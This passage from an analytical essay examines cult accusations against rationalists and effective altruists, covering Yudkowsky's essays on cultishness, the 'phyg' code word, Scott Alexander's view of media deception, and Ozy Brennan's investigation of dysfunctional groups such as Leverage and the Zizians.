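Some of the best objections came from the comments. One reader pointed out that the same defence would clear almost any religion, because believers seldom think they have joined a cult. They also thought that arguing over definitions made rationalists look worse, since dangerous groups do it too. They recommended copying the Mormons, who gave up polygamy, condemned violence by people who called themselves Mormons, and took offence at insults. This might improve the community's reputation, but a harmful group could follow most of the advice too.

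Another commenter argued that rationalists have no formal membership, so they can't expel anyone, and critics can always count the Zizians or Bankman-Fried as members.

A reader who had spent time in Berkeley opened an account to say that the post would have been easier to trust if it had admitted some worrying habits. Someone replied that LessWrong's members had upvoted this criticism, which a cult would be unlikely to do. A third person described growing up in a religion that taught its missionaries to listen to people's doubts while having none themselves. If both rude and polite responses to criticism count as signs of a cult, neither is much use as evidence.

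Effective altruists had conceded more in their own discussions. *Is EA a cult?*, a post on their forum, described the movement as a stranger might see it, with members spending a lot of money and energy on winning converts. The author did not consider the movement a cult in the extreme sense, but thought people who got that impression were "not crazy".

### Yudkowsky's warning and the word "phyg"

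Yudkowsky rejected arguments from checklists of cult traits in *Cultish Countercultishness*, published on 30 December 2007. He described online disputes in which the accuser finds one item that fits, the defender finds one that doesn't, and each declares the matter settled. He noted that many of the items also describe companies and political parties. *How to prevent EA from ever turning into a cult*, published anonymously, later reported that a search for an established academic checklist had found none.

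Yudkowsky had set out his view earlier that month in *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*. By coincidence, the essay opens with Metz, then a writer for The Register, who had alleged that a secret mailing list of Wikipedia administrators was obsessed with banning critics. Yudkowsky argued that if this was true, ordinary human nature could explain it, because people who share a cause tend to favour insiders, overrate their big idea and look up to leaders. He added that even people who call their cause "rationality" have to keep resisting these habits, just as a house stays cool in summer only while the air conditioning is running.

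Yudkowsky wanted people to ask "How much cultishness and where?" instead of whether a group was a cult. Reporters could use this question too, because the answer may be "a lot" for Leverage and "very little" for most readers of LessWrong. It also directs attention to conduct. Yudkowsky wrote that if a group deprives people of sleep or threatens dissenters with beatings, anyone wondering whether to join already has the answer, whether or not they call the group a cult.

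Yudkowsky wrote the essay as a general warning and did not examine his own circle in it. An early commenter asked whether readers of a blog about bias were becoming more honest or just "more skilled at rationalising". Less than three years later, Yudkowsky banned discussion of Roko's basilisk on LessWrong.

Yudkowsky predicted that people would misunderstand him and respond, "Aha, so you're admitting you're a cult!" By March 2012, Google was completing "less wrong c" with "cult", as a member reported in *Cult impressions of Less Wrong*. Another member blamed Yudkowsky's essays, arguing that people who saw so much discussion of cults assumed there was a reason for it. The first member doubted this and suspected the site's introduction, which told newcomers that some people considered the Sequences "the most important work they have ever read". He tried to tone the page down, but another editor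 kept reversing his changes.

Members also tried to hide the word "cult" from search engines by writing "phyg". According to LessWrong's page on the coded spelling, members discussed cults partly because they wondered about LessWrong itself, where readers were very enthusiastic and "there sure was a charismatic leader". The page history shows that a member created a joking entry for "phyg" in April 2017 that began "Clearly not Less Wrong". A later version was less defensive, saying that the site "may or may not be" one.

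The code word probably had little effect on Google's suggestions, which depend mostly on what people type into the search box. Using it also gave critics another argument. In *If manipulating Google rank is mark of cultishness*, a commenter on LessWrong called it a dishonest trick and argued that if members often discussed the charge, search results should show it. That is a harsh judgement of a simple cipher that the site openly explains. But the commenter was right that the cipher changed only what strangers could find, not why they were searching.

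### Scott Alexander on how the press misleads

In December 2022, nearly two years after the New York Times article about him, Scott Alexander argued that news media rarely make up facts. He restated the argument on 29 December in *I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In his view, outlets as different as the New York Times and the conspiracy site Infowars mislead people by reporting some facts and leaving out others that would change their meaning.

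Readers had sent Alexander counterexamples, including an Infowars article suggesting that nobody had died in the Sandy Hook school shooting. He found that the article relied on a real FBI table, which showed no murders in the town that year. The table used reports from local police, but state police had investigated the shooting. He called the article "deceptive and repugnant", but pointed out that Infowars had not invented the table.

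His main concern was censorship. If misleading articles consist mostly of true facts, nobody can ban misinformation without deciding which facts matter. His argument also describes much of the coverage of rationalists well, though he was not writing about it. Scott Aaronson had made nearly the same complaint about the Times article in 2021. In a passage quoted in Assistant Village Idiot's *More on Slate Star Codex* (2021), he wrote that "you could make anything sound shady" with the same techniques. Metz's two sentences about Charles Murray fit this description, as do the survey figures in Harper's.

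Alexander's argument is a poor guide to the rest of the coverage because it does not account for errors of fact, such as IFLScience's misattributed quotation or Max Read's miscount of the Zizian murders. These were presumably honest mistakes, so they don't refute a claim about lying. But a reader who learns from Alexander to look only for missing context may not notice them.

Alexander also sets news outlets an easy test, which they can pass by accurately quoting someone else's falsehood, though he accepts that such reporting can be irresponsible. He had made a related argument in Astral Codex Ten in January 2022, that even a liberal who distrusts Fox News would believe its report of a mass shooting at a stadium. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Bounded Distrust*, "Would that it were that simple." He agreed that people can learn from a source they distrust, but only if they understand its unwritten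 rules, and he considered understanding them a difficult skill.

Every article leaves something out, so a critic who objects to an omission has to name the missing fact and explain why it matters. Aaronson did this when he complained that Metz had omitted the rationalists' early warnings about covid-19. Extra context does not always help the person described. Owen Cotton-Barratt added several details to TIME's account of his behaviour but still resigned. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that "tribal defensiveness" sometimes affected how Alexander's readers thought about the New York Times.

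Alexander's argument applies to the community's defenders too. The contest for critics and GiveWell's published records are real, but none of the ten answers in the LessWrong post mentions Leverage, Black Lotus or the Zizians.

### Ozy Brennan's investigation

Ozy Brennan wrote about all three in "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?", which Asterisk also published in August 2025. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with these and similar groups, and others who knew the community's early history. Brennan had personal ties to some of them, including "the dad of my kid's best friend". Despite the headline, Brennan mostly called the groups "dysfunctional", to avoid an argument about what counts as a cult.

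Brennan thought the Sequences attract people who hope some authority will perfect their thinking and give them a part in saving the world. Many who ended up in bad groups were also poor, mentally ill or cut off from their families, which made it harder for them to leave. These factors did not fully explain why people ended up in such groups. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community, and he believed just as strongly in its cause, but other members at Benton House, the first rationalist group house, helped him learn useful skills and recover.

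Brennan asked people about daily life in their groups. People in or close to the dysfunctional groups remembered exhausting conversations about one another's motives, including ten-hour discussions of whether someone who ate the last crisp was planning to let the others down. People from groups that had turned out well remembered learning to drive or getting a first programming job. Inside Leverage, too, teams with a practical task, such as launching a cryptocurrency, did better than teams that spent their time examining one another's minds. This comparison is useful because the teams belonged to the same institute, though healthier people may have chosen the practical work.

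Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed with academics, who often treat a group's beliefs as less important than its methods of control. Brent Dill had persuaded some followers that he was a genius held back by depression, so curing him would be worth almost any sacrifice. Others believed AI was about to end humanity but could not get a job preventing it, and attached themselves to any project that seemed likely to help.

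Isolation made these beliefs harder to question. When a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill asked several others for their opinions, then sent the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. Brennan also blamed mainstream rationalists for part of the isolation. Leverage's staff had to justify their employer whenever they went to a party, so they went to fewer parties.

Brennan's conclusions about the Zizians are the least reliable. The article calls these conclusions "inherently speculative", since the group has no former members to interview, but unequivocally attributes the violence to the group's belief in never backing down. Prosecutors, and Christopher Beam in the New York Times, have pointed to more ordinary motives, such as silencing a witness and revenge. Brennan, a rationalist, was therefore more critical of rationalist ideas on this point than the New York Times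 was.

Brennan's theory resembles the one Read (2025) proposed in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults*, but Brennan had talked to people who lived in such groups and could therefore also explain why some of the groups had gone well. TIME's larger and better-documented investigation is stronger evidence about particular acts of abuse, while Brennan's article better explains how a group of well-meaning people can gradually make one another miserable.

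Neither article shows whether such groups are more common among rationalists than elsewhere. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists were only "more interestingly dysfunctional" than other people, but ten interviews can't test that. Brennan's advice would be sensible either way. It includes keeping work, housing and therapy separate, having friends outside the community, and being honest with newcomers about their chances of finding a job in AI safety.

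Outsiders took Brennan's article seriously, though not always as Brennan intended. Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, called it "fascinating" and repeated most of its explanations, but left out Benton House. He concluded that rationalism contains "a germ of madness" that could infect "an entire population", a much broader claim than Brennan had made about half a dozen small groups. He also described Leverage's "debugging" in the present tense, six years after the original organisation broke up.

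The article drew hundreds of comments on the technology forum Hacker News. One reader praised its "proper original research" and regretted that most other commenters simply mocked rationalists. Another considered the article the only fair treatment of the subject, and found this unsurprising because Asterisk was "basically 'rationalist magazine'". A third thought it was fine to read such articles, think "definitely a cult" and ignore what the members believed, although most of Brennan's interviewees had taken great pains to explain that the beliefs were the main problem.
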